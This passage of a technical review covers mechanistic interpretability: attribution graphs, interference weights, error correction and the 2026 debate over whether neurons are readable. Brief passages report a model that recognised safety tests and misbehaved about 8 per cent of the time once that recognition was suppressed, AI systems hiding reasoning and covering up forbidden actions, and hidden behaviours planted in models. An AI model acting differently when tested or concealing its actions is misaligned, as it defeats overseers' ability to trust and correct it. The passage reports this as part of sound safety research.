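The researchers could now run the 18-layer model with the transcoder in place of all its MLP layers, a setup they call the replacement model. Its most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of a varied set of prompts. This figure excludes the easiest cases, because they had left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with at least 80 per cent confidence. Still, an explanation of the replacement model would often explain a prediction that the original did not make.

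To study a particular prompt, they therefore make a local version that corrects for the errors. At every layer and token position, they measure the difference between the MLP's output and the transcoder's, and add it back as a constant. They also fix the attention patterns and the denominators used to rescale the residual stream at their values in the original model. The local version then gives exactly the same output as the original model.

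This exact match is not evidence that the explanation is right, because the constants would make even a bad transcoder match. Suppose an MLP layer adds 10 to some direction and the latents add only 8, of which one latent contributes 3. The error term supplies the missing 2. If a researcher doubles that latent, the error term stays at 2 and the local version adds 13, but the original layer might add quite a different amount after a corresponding change.

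### The attribution graph

Fixing the attention patterns and denominators leaves only one nonlinear step, the threshold of each latent. The researchers can therefore divide a latent's input exactly among its sources:

contribution of s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

The weight sums all the direct routes from s to t, through the residual stream and through attention heads that move information between positions. The contributions to t add up to its input before the threshold. An attribution graph shows these contributions as arrows. Its nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active latents, the error terms and the most likely outputs. Error terms have outgoing arrows but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

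Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of arrows. The researchers calculate how much each node influences the output along all paths and remove the least influential nodes. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the share of the behavior that the graph explains by 20 per cent. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows, so they group similar latents by hand.

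### How a model completes an acronym

In one example, the 18-layer model continues the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model can't have memorized the acronym.

The graph has three main paths, from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Three latents respond to the word "digital" in different contexts, but only its first letter matters here, so the researchers treat them as one. The latents for each word activate others that promote its first letter in the right position. These feed into latents that promote "DA" followed by another letter, and into latents that promote "DAG" as a whole. Other latents detect that the text is in the middle of an acronym that starts with N.

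To test this, the researchers went back to the original model and reversed the sign of each group's activations in turn. Suppressing the latents for a word also suppressed those for its first letter. The group for "DA" became less active when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as the graph predicted.

A second prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", gave a different structure. One path led from "plays" and "sport" to sports in general, and another from "Michael Jordan" to basketball. Suppressing the start of either path greatly reduced the logit for "basketball" but affected the other path much less, as expected if the two run in parallel.

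These tests are fairly coarse. The researchers changed whole groups of latents, usually checked only the direction of the effect, and chose the range of layers where the intervention worked best. They also kept the attention patterns fixed, so the tests could not detect effects caused by changes in where the model attends.

### How far the graphs can be trusted

Broader tests gave mixed results. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first latent from the original model. The same changes to the local version and the original had effects that pointed in similar directions one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, and larger dictionaries were if anything slightly worse. Graphs may therefore describe a few neighboring steps reasonably well but a long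 chain poorly.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The graphs from *Circuit Tracing* gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of prompts. The published examples therefore show the method's successes rather than its typical results.

Fixed attention is one of the main reasons for failure. For example, an induction head completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", because it looks for the token that followed the earlier "Aunt". The graph for Haiku shows only that the earlier "Sally" promotes "Sally" as the next token. It doesn't show why the model attended to that earlier token, which the analysis of two-layer transformers had already explained in 2021.

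Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. When Haiku correctly chose "(B) 1945" as the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer to a latent for tokens after "(b)" but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was right. The researchers looked further and found three latents that seem to mark correct answers. Interventions confirmed that these latents mattered, but the rest of the researchers' explanation is conjecture.

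An attention score depends on two positions, so one could explain it with pairs of latents, one from each position. If about a hundred latents are active at each position, a single score in a single head involves about 10,000 pairs. By November 2025, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) had begun to explain attention patterns with such pairs.

The graphs can also miss inactive latents. Haiku has latents that represent being unable to answer a question, and familiar names suppress them. Explaining why it answers a question about Michael Jordan requires knowing that these latents would otherwise have been active. The researchers found them by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin". Error terms can also hide the computation. When the researchers asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were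 error terms, so the researchers could not trace the source of Haiku's refusal.

Even a correct graph may not apply to similar prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no latent that was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had more specific latents, which is the feature splitting that Bricken and colleagues had seen in the one-layer model.

### A test on a known mechanism

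In May 2025, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* made the method available for open models. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* tests the method on a mechanism that researchers had already worked out by other means.

Goodfire studied GPT-2 small using prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer has to be later than 11. Hanna and colleagues had shown in 2023 that certain neurons in the model promote later years and suppress earlier ones. Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 latents, about 79 of them active at a time. Its token accuracy was 59 per cent, which Goodfire considers consistent with Anthropic's results. Goodfire used one prompt to select the most influential latents, then varied the starting year to see what each one did.

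They found relevant latents without the laborious experiments of the earlier study. One very influential latent fired before larger years in lists of dates, including one in Roman numerals. But on the test prompts, it mostly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year. Another was active only when the war started between 1706 and 1714, and a third only for 1711. These two look more like entries in a table than a general comparison. Another influential latent favored small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs. Yet another promoted even numbers after odd ones and fired in phrases like "pros and cons".

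The results were less tidy than those of Hanna and colleagues, perhaps partly because Goodfire chose the latents from one prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Goodfire also measured only each latent's direct effect on the logits, ignoring how latents interact. The test supports using the method to look for relevant parts of a computation, but gives less reason to trust how the method divides the computation into parts.

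### Interference weights

An attribution graph describes a single prompt. A general account of the model would need the weights between latents, which are the same for every prompt. But when the Anthropic researchers listed the strongest connections of a latent that promotes the names of games, many of those connections were to latents with no clear relation to games.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, explain this with the toy model of superposition. That network compresses features with a matrix W and reads them out again with Wᵀ, so the effective weights between input and output features are

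U = WᵀW

The network's job is to copy every feature, so ideally each feature would have a weight of 1 to itself and 0 to all the others. In the pentagon of five features, extra weights between different features cause the false readings for absent features. Olah and colleagues call these interference weights. They are real connections in the network, but the network would do at least as well without them.

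Removing the small weights would not solve the problem, because some of the unwanted weights in the pentagon, at −0.81, are nearly as large in magnitude as the useful weight of 1. Olah and colleagues also trained a network on a less regular task, with 128 features in 16 dimensions and useful weights of many sizes. The useful and unwanted weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them.

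In a simpler case with 100 features in 20 dimensions, training a second network from a different random seed helped to distinguish useful weights from interference weights. The useful weights were clearly positive in both networks, while the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. Similarly, the Arabic latents in the two one-layer transformers both promoted Arabic tokens but had largely unrelated effects on other tokens. This similarity suggests that language models have interference weights too, though Olah and colleagues describe their results as preliminary and ask readers to have low confidence in them.

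A more principled test is to remove each weight and see whether the loss rises, but with 30 million latents, there are about 900 trillion pairs to test. Methods that need less compute favor connections between latents that are often active together. In *Circuit Tracing*, this made many more of the game latent's connections interpretable. But if one latent always prevents another from firing, the two are never active together, so these methods would discard an important connection.

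Interference weights may be safe to ignore when studying what a model has learned to do, but not when studying how someone could attack it, because they may be one cause of adversarial examples. Olah and colleagues lean towards this view but are not fully convinced. They think interference weights may be the main obstacle to understanding a model's circuits beyond single prompts.

### Do language models correct interference?

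If every layer added new interference, the total could drown out the features in a deep model. Theoretical work on computation in superposition therefore predicts that the model must correct errors as it goes, preserving changes along feature directions and damping others. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this prediction.

They rotated a language model's activations slightly towards a chosen direction at an early layer, and measured how much the activations changed near the end. Small rotations had almost no effect. For each direction, they recorded how far they had to rotate before the later change passed a threshold. They did the same for mixtures of two directions and fitted the results with

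(u₁/r₁)ᵖ + (u₂/r₂)ᵖ = 1

Here u₁ and u₂ are the amounts of each direction in the mixture at the threshold, and r₁ and r₂ are the amounts needed when each direction is used alone. If p is 2, mixtures are as effective as the original directions after adjusting for their different sensitivities. If p is greater than 2, a mixture needs a larger push, so the original directions are special. For two equally sensitive directions, an equal mixture needs a push 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as either direction alone.

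These were the average values of p in Gemma 2 9B:

| Type of direction | Average p |
|---|---|
| Difference between matched prompts, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 |
| SAE latents | 2.28 |
| Directions found by searching for large later effects | 2.21 |
| Difference between unrelated prompts | 2.05 |
| Principal components | 2.03 |
| Random | 2.03 |

The directions that might be features had values above 2, and the controls had values close to 2. The result for matched prompts held in five other language models. The comparison with unrelated prompts is particularly useful because the researchers constructed both kinds of direction in the same way, but only the matched prompts differed by a consistent concept.

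The effect is small. At p = 2.3, an equal mixture needs a push only about 5 per cent larger than a single direction does. But the tested directions are probably imperfect copies of the model's features, which would weaken the effect. In a toy network that removes noise from known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true directions, and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

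A value of p above 2 also fits superposition. With p = 2, the response depends on a quadratic formula with at most as many independent axes as the space has dimensions, so it can't single out a larger number of feature directions. The experiment is therefore some of the better evidence that large language models respond differently to feature directions than to other directions, but it does not establish that they correct errors in the way the theory describes. The model might instead pull unusual activations back towards a curved surface on which normal activations lie. In preliminary experiments, searching for directions with a high p also turned up some that did not otherwise behave like features.

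### Splitting the weights

Another approach is to divide a model's weights, rather than its activations, into meaningful parts. Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition in 2025. It looks for components that add up to the network's original weights, where each component is as simple as possible and only a few are needed for any input. A component can include weights from several layers, so it could capture a mechanism spread across them. It would also be part of the original network, unlike a transcoder, which only approximates part of it.

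Braun and colleagues tested the method on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew. It separated the features in the toy model of superposition and the functions in the 50-neuron network that was later the subject of the compressed computation dispute. It also identified mechanisms spread over more than one layer. These networks are much easier to analyze than a language model trained on ordinary text.

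Olah and colleagues question the assumption that the weights of a network's components add up to the weights of the network. Suppose a network has to double two features, which it stores in opposite directions in one dimension. A single weight of 2 doubles both. If each feature had its own component with a weight of 2, the components would add up to 4 instead of 2. One could treat the shared weight as a single component, but that becomes less natural when features overlap only partly and so share only part of their weights.

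### Two teams change their aims

The two largest industrial teams working on these methods have since moved away from trying to explain whole networks. Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (1 December 2025) that it would instead work on specific safety problems and measure progress by how well its methods solved them.

The team was disappointed with its own and others' progress towards complete reverse-engineering. Dictionary methods left a large, persistent error, and networks compensated for removed parts, which made experiments hard to interpret. Models that were readable by design still looked too expensive to compete with the most capable ones. Most existing methods also worked poorly on models that reason at length and act over many steps. Meanwhile, newer models had begun to do things worth explaining, such as recognizing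 when someone was testing them.

The DeepMind team's main example was the Anthropic work on steering Claude Sonnet, which the team's leader, Nanda, cited in the December talk. Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared never to misbehave in safety tests, but it often identified them as tests. Researchers took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations as it ran. This partly suppressed the model's recognition of tests, and it then misbehaved about 8 per cent of the time. Nanda argued that the result was valuable even though the researchers understood little of what was happening inside the model. The team thought that most additional researchers would achieve more on practical problems, but it did not call for an end to ambitious reverse-engineering.

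A year later, on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*. The team had long aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, Lindsey wrote. It now prioritizes work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and research that describes models' thinking at other levels of abstraction.

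Lindsey's reasons concern current models more than the failures of particular methods. Developers often check a model by reading its written reasoning, but Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Methods that inspect activations may catch what the text leaves out. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators need to explain such behavior long before anyone is likely to have a complete account of a model's circuits.

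## The 2026 re-examination of neurons

Researchers built sparse autoencoders and transcoders because they had concluded that most single neurons in language models were unreadable. In 2025 and 2026, several groups re-examined the neurons and argued that this conclusion was wrong, or at least out of date. The question matters because an MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, so breaking the layer down into neurons leaves no reconstruction error, whereas sparse autoencoders and transcoders do leave some.

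### The case against neurons

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI automated the study of neurons. GPT-4 wrote a description of each neuron in a GPT-2 model from texts that activated it, then used only the description to predict the neuron's activations. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 per cent of the neurons were interpretable, according to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) by Nick Cammarata, who started the project at OpenAI and now works at Goodfire. Poor predictions did not necessarily mean that a neuron was uninterpretable, since GPT-4 could have written a poor description or made bad predictions from a good one.

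A convincing description of a neuron could still be wrong. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the strongest examples for a neuron in the language model BERT could suggest one concept in one collection of text and a different concept in another. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) list this among the reasons researchers moved away from neurons. Representations also seemed to change from one layer to the next, and a single fact seemed to involve many neurons. The median neuron in the one-layer transformer scored 0 out of 14 for readability, which was further evidence against interpreting individual neurons.

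### InceptionV1 again

Cammarata helped make the original case for superposition as a co-author of *Zoom In*. *Zoom In* presented a neuron that responded to both cats and cars, and a circuit that spread a car feature over dog neurons. Cammarata now argues that the researchers misread both.

The circuit would be an example of superposition only if something later in the network recovered "car" from the pattern across the dog neurons. Cammarata reports that nothing uses that combination. He also never saw another circuit of this kind and knows of no other in the literature. The example was already inconclusive because the researchers had not counted the layer's features, and his account makes it much weaker.

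The new interpretation of the cat-and-car neuron is that it responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars, according to the news site newsroomamerica.com (2026), which summarized reporting by MIT Technology Review. In 2020, Olah and colleagues looked for a feature that cats and cars share and concluded that there was none. The most direct test is to measure the neuron's response to V shapes that belong to neither.

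Cammarata's main experiment was to retrain InceptionV1 with the same model size and training data, but using methods researchers have since found to help deep layers learn better. In the retrained network, 99 to 100 per cent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata blames the original result on weaknesses in the architecture that made the later layers "overflow", and on interpretability tools that made the result look worse than it was.

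He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly readable. In a small network, one neuron might respond to many kinds of car, while a larger network had separate neurons for specific kinds. If a shortage of neurons caused superposition, one would expect neurons in the small networks to respond to both cars and something unrelated.

This result fits the toy model of superposition better than it seems to. When Elhage and colleagues gave their toy network correlated features and too few dimensions to represent them separately, it merged them into one direction. Different kinds of car have much in common, so a small network may lose little by treating them alike. The toy networks gave features overlapping directions mainly when the features were independent and rare, and natural images may contain fewer such features than researchers assumed.

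The retraining shows that a network of InceptionV1's size can learn its task with readable neurons, so its size did not force the original's neurons to be polysemantic. It does not show whether the original used superposition. Jermyn and colleagues had trained toy networks that reached the same loss with monosemantic or polysemantic neurons, depending only on the learning rate, so the original InceptionV1 could also have used superposition without needing to.

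Cammarata therefore also retrained the network with its original architecture, which again produced messy late layers. He followed the least readable neurons he could find as they developed, and saw them expand to neighboring, reasonable concepts rather than arbitrary ones. This is more direct evidence about the original design, but it depends on his judgment of which concepts are neighbors.

### How a neuron grows

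Cammarata calls this pattern recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one function, adds related ones, and then adds others related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron could easily call it polysemantic.

He and his colleagues also audited Qwen3-32B, an open language model. Its neurons differ from the ReLU neurons in most toy models. Each has two sets of input weights, g and u, and computes

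activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

where x is the residual stream and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^−z), a smooth relative of the ReLU. The first factor works as a gate. If g · x is 3 and u · x is 2, the activation is 5.7. If u · x is −2 instead, the activation is −5.7. If g · x is −3, the gate is nearly closed, and a u · x of 2 gives only −0.28. The neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed output vector w, so it can push the residual stream strongly along w or strongly the opposite way. The audit treated these two signs as separate "poles".

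| Type of pole in Qwen3-32B | Estimated share |
|---|---|
| One main job, often with small related offshoots | about 90% |
| Two related jobs | about 7% |
| Not yet understood | about 2–4% |

This 90 per cent and the 1.7 per cent from 2023 measure different things. Bills and colleagues scored how well a description predicted activations in an older model, while the audit checked whether the things a pole responds to belong together. The audit also counted poles instead of neurons, which raises the figure because a neuron with two unrelated jobs, one for each sign, counts as two clean poles. Counting poles is reasonable, since the two signs have opposite effects on the model, but the result doesn't show how many whole neurons have a single job.

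Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and the essay a working hypothesis. He notes that the 90 per cent figure depends on how weak an activation one counts. For example, a neuron for Donald Trump also activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and one for the *Titanic* activates weakly on other voyages and steam engines. Some neurons appeared to have a second function only because of limits in the tools. The *Titanic* neuron often fired when the next word was "boat", which the software missed because it used only the preceding text. In small samples that he studied more closely, about 97 per cent of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures when he counted only strong activations.

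### Goodfire's tests of the claim

In November 2026, a companion paper by Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, provided more systematic evidence from a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which each MLP layer consists of many small networks called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts, and one shared expert is always active.

The researchers described three ways neurons could be poor units. Single neurons might rarely have roles of their own, and the roles might belong instead to groups of neurons or to directions. A neuron might respond strongly to so many different things that no short description fits it. Or no description might be precise enough to predict when a neuron fires.

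To test the first possibility, the researchers kept only the 320 strongest of the selected experts' 4,096 neuron activations in each layer for each token, and left the shared expert alone. Setting the other 92.2 per cent to zero raised the model's loss by 2.9 per cent. Neurons affected later computation mostly through their most extreme activations, roughly the highest 3 per cent and the most negative 3 per cent of all those recorded.

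Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons made a given neuron fire and which later neurons used its output, rather than only checking whether the texts that activate it look alike. They then grouped the cases into what they call modes. Two texts on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same job in both. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. Others had a few, and the researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. One neuron mainly concerns Colorado but has a rare mode for "tornado".

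For the third, AI agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model then used the descriptions in several tests:

- It could tell whether a neuron would fire in a passage, as opposed to random text, with 95 per cent accuracy.
- It could simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting the simulated values back into the model recovered 73 per cent of the damage that any simulation could have repaired.
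- It could write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The second test is the most informative because it measures how much of the loss caused by removing a neuron can be undone by simulating the neuron from its description. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73 per cent would mean undoing about 0.006. The comparison with random text is much easier, since a description that says "cars" will do well even if the neuron responds only to sports cars. Using the description to write text that activates the neuron strongly proves that it captures an important part of what the neuron responds to, but would not reveal a second, weaker meaning.

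Together, these results are better evidence than rating examples by eye, and they show that many neurons in this model have short descriptions with real predictive power. However, they mostly concern strong activations and do not measure how often a neuron's modes are unrelated in meaning.

### What a neuron writes

Researchers in the older studies mostly judged neurons by what makes them fire. Shone and Dunlap, in Anthropic's fellowship program, looked instead at what each neuron adds to the residual stream. They interpreted these output vectors with a tool called the J-lens and checked the results by switching neurons off or moving their output to other layers.

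For example, one neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B pushes the model's output toward "John" both in prompts about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and in prompts about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs because the two subjects are unrelated. An existing automated description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the absolute-value network that Elhage and colleagues studied, a neuron shared by two features changed the outputs for both whenever it fired. If language models often computed this way, their neurons should often add two unrelated concepts at once.

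The result does not rule out weaker forms of the same thing, because a vector can have one component large enough for the J-lens to pick out and many small ones that it misses. The rest of the model must also still determine which John the text is about, so a readable output is only part of an explanation.

Shone and Dunlap also answer the other two objections. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers, so researchers can directly compare neurons from different layers. Facts did involve many neurons, and making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This resembles the bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues found in arithmetic.

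If neurons have meanings, they should also be useful without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text, selecting them by the examples that activated them most strongly, their descriptions and their outputs. The neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. SAE latents had also done worse than trained classifiers in Google DeepMind's tests, so using neurons instead does not seem to remove that disadvantage, though it requires neither a dictionary nor labels.

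Neurons did better at steering, where adding a neuron's output vector changed a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Comparing a model's neurons before and after further training also helped an auditor find behaviors that researchers had hidden in it. In another experiment, Shone and Dunlap examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it.

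### Circuits made of neurons

The research lab Transluce had traced circuits through neurons in November 2025, a year before Goodfire's essay. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared MLP neurons with SAE latents as units for such circuits. They found the neurons that mattered for a task by using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in each neuron would change the output.

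About 100 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement, the task of choosing between "is" and "are". The researchers also found a circuit for questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital. They conclude that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs, so a circuit made of neurons need not have more parts than one made of SAE features.

This removes one of the main practical reasons for using a dictionary, at least on these tasks. The neurons may still be hard to read, because a short list can contain neurons with several meanings. The tasks are also narrow. Subject-verb agreement depends on one property of the text, whereas predicting the next word in an ordinary document can depend on many.

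### The count for a whole prediction

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity on all predictions, but in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It allowed the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss and measured how many neurons each model needed for each token.

In all four families of ordinary, "dense" models, the larger versions needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, about 1.3 million compared with 37,000, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold.

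| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

These numbers don't measure whether individual neurons are readable, and all 286,000 could have clear descriptions. But nobody could follow that many at once, so a full account of even one prediction would need some way of grouping them. The cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku used only about 235 latents per token, though the count may be this low largely because the transcoder leaves some of the model's computation unexplained.

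The headline figure of 7.8 per cent for Goodfire's own model also depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues left the shared expert untouched. When inneratom-ai included it in the count, the model was keeping about 18 per cent of its active neurons. Ranking the neurons of all the experts together reduced the share needed to 12 per cent.

In mixture-of-experts models, neurons in the experts looked unusually selective, but the router had already selected the tokens they received. An expert that receives mostly code, for example, has few chances to fire on poetry. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a standard clustering method in place of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The router's sorting therefore explained much of their apparent selectivity. Nobody has yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the result may differ because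 the router depends much less on which token it receives.

### Weak activations and the choice of text

The absolute-value network and the SoLU models both gave reason to worry that a neuron whose strong activations have a clear meaning may also represent other features when it activates weakly.

The Goodfire experiment is a partial answer, since removing the network's weakest activations raised its loss by only 2.9 per cent. But if those activations were only noise, removing them should not have raised the loss at all, though some of the rise may have come from setting them to zero instead of to their average. A small rise can also hide damage to rare abilities, because the loss is an average over many easy predictions. The GPT-4 dictionary's high score was a different measure, but it averaged over easy predictions too and had the same weakness.

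It is also hard to say what counts as one concept. "Colorado" and "tornado" share no meaning, but both end in "ado". The step from "iy" to "do it yourself" seems natural once explained, but people can find a connection between many pairs of things if they look for one. Cammarata thinks the exact boundary matters little and the reason things share a neuron matters more. That makes the neuron's history in training important evidence. If the neuron began responding to "diy" before "do it yourself", that order supports the explanation in a way that examples from the finished model cannot.

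Another gap is text that the tests left out. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks which prompts and documents Goodfire used, since an explanation is most valuable when a model does something unexpected. testingthewaters suggests testing the descriptions on invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens known to cause strange behavior, system prompts and jailbreaks. What Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT is a reason to run such tests. A rare second meaning could still escape notice in a collection of 10 billion tokens, though a common one is less likely to.

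### Superposition without polysemantic neurons

Language models could still rely on superposition even if every neuron had one clear meaning. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that the two ideas in its title are separate. Much of the evidence for superposition in language models concerns the residual stream, which has no neurons.

Readable neurons may even strengthen the case for superposition in the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers of 14,336 neurons, and all 458,752 write to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, which is 112 neurons per dimension. Many neurons may write the same concept, or reuse a direction whose earlier concept is no longer needed. But if they write many more than 4,096 distinct concepts, and if a direction keeps its meaning across layers, as Shone and Dunlap found, most of the directions for those concepts cannot be at right angles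 to one another.

The overlapping token directions in the output layer also support superposition without assuming anything about neurons, as do Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiments on error correction. Cammarata's findings do not contradict any of this evidence. His argument is strongest against the narrower claim that superposition explains why neurons in the MLP layers look confusing.

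There is also evidence that neurons miss some features, such as the extra curve orientations that Gorton's sparse autoencoder found in InceptionV1. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) compared neurons with principal components in AlexNet, an older image classifier, and found that the components gave more complete and more interpretable explanations. Cammarata considers the old architectures of both networks part of the problem, so the same comparison on his retrained InceptionV1 would be more informative.

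### How researchers responded

Some researchers considered the essay a breakthrough. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work while the company was discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

Others were much less enthusiastic, according to the summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how the best models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression. Nanda, whose team at Google DeepMind had worked extensively on SAEs, found it interesting but did not think it significantly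 changed the overall picture.

Potts's criticism applies more to the broad claim about neural networks than to the later measurements, which anyone can repeat on open models. Hilton's is harder to answer, because a description of a neuron shows roughly when it fires and what it writes, but not how hundreds of thousands of neurons produce a plan or a decision to deceive. Cammarata agrees that some readers took his claims too far and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. inneratom-ai also plans to check his 90 per cent estimate with a study that labels neurons independently.
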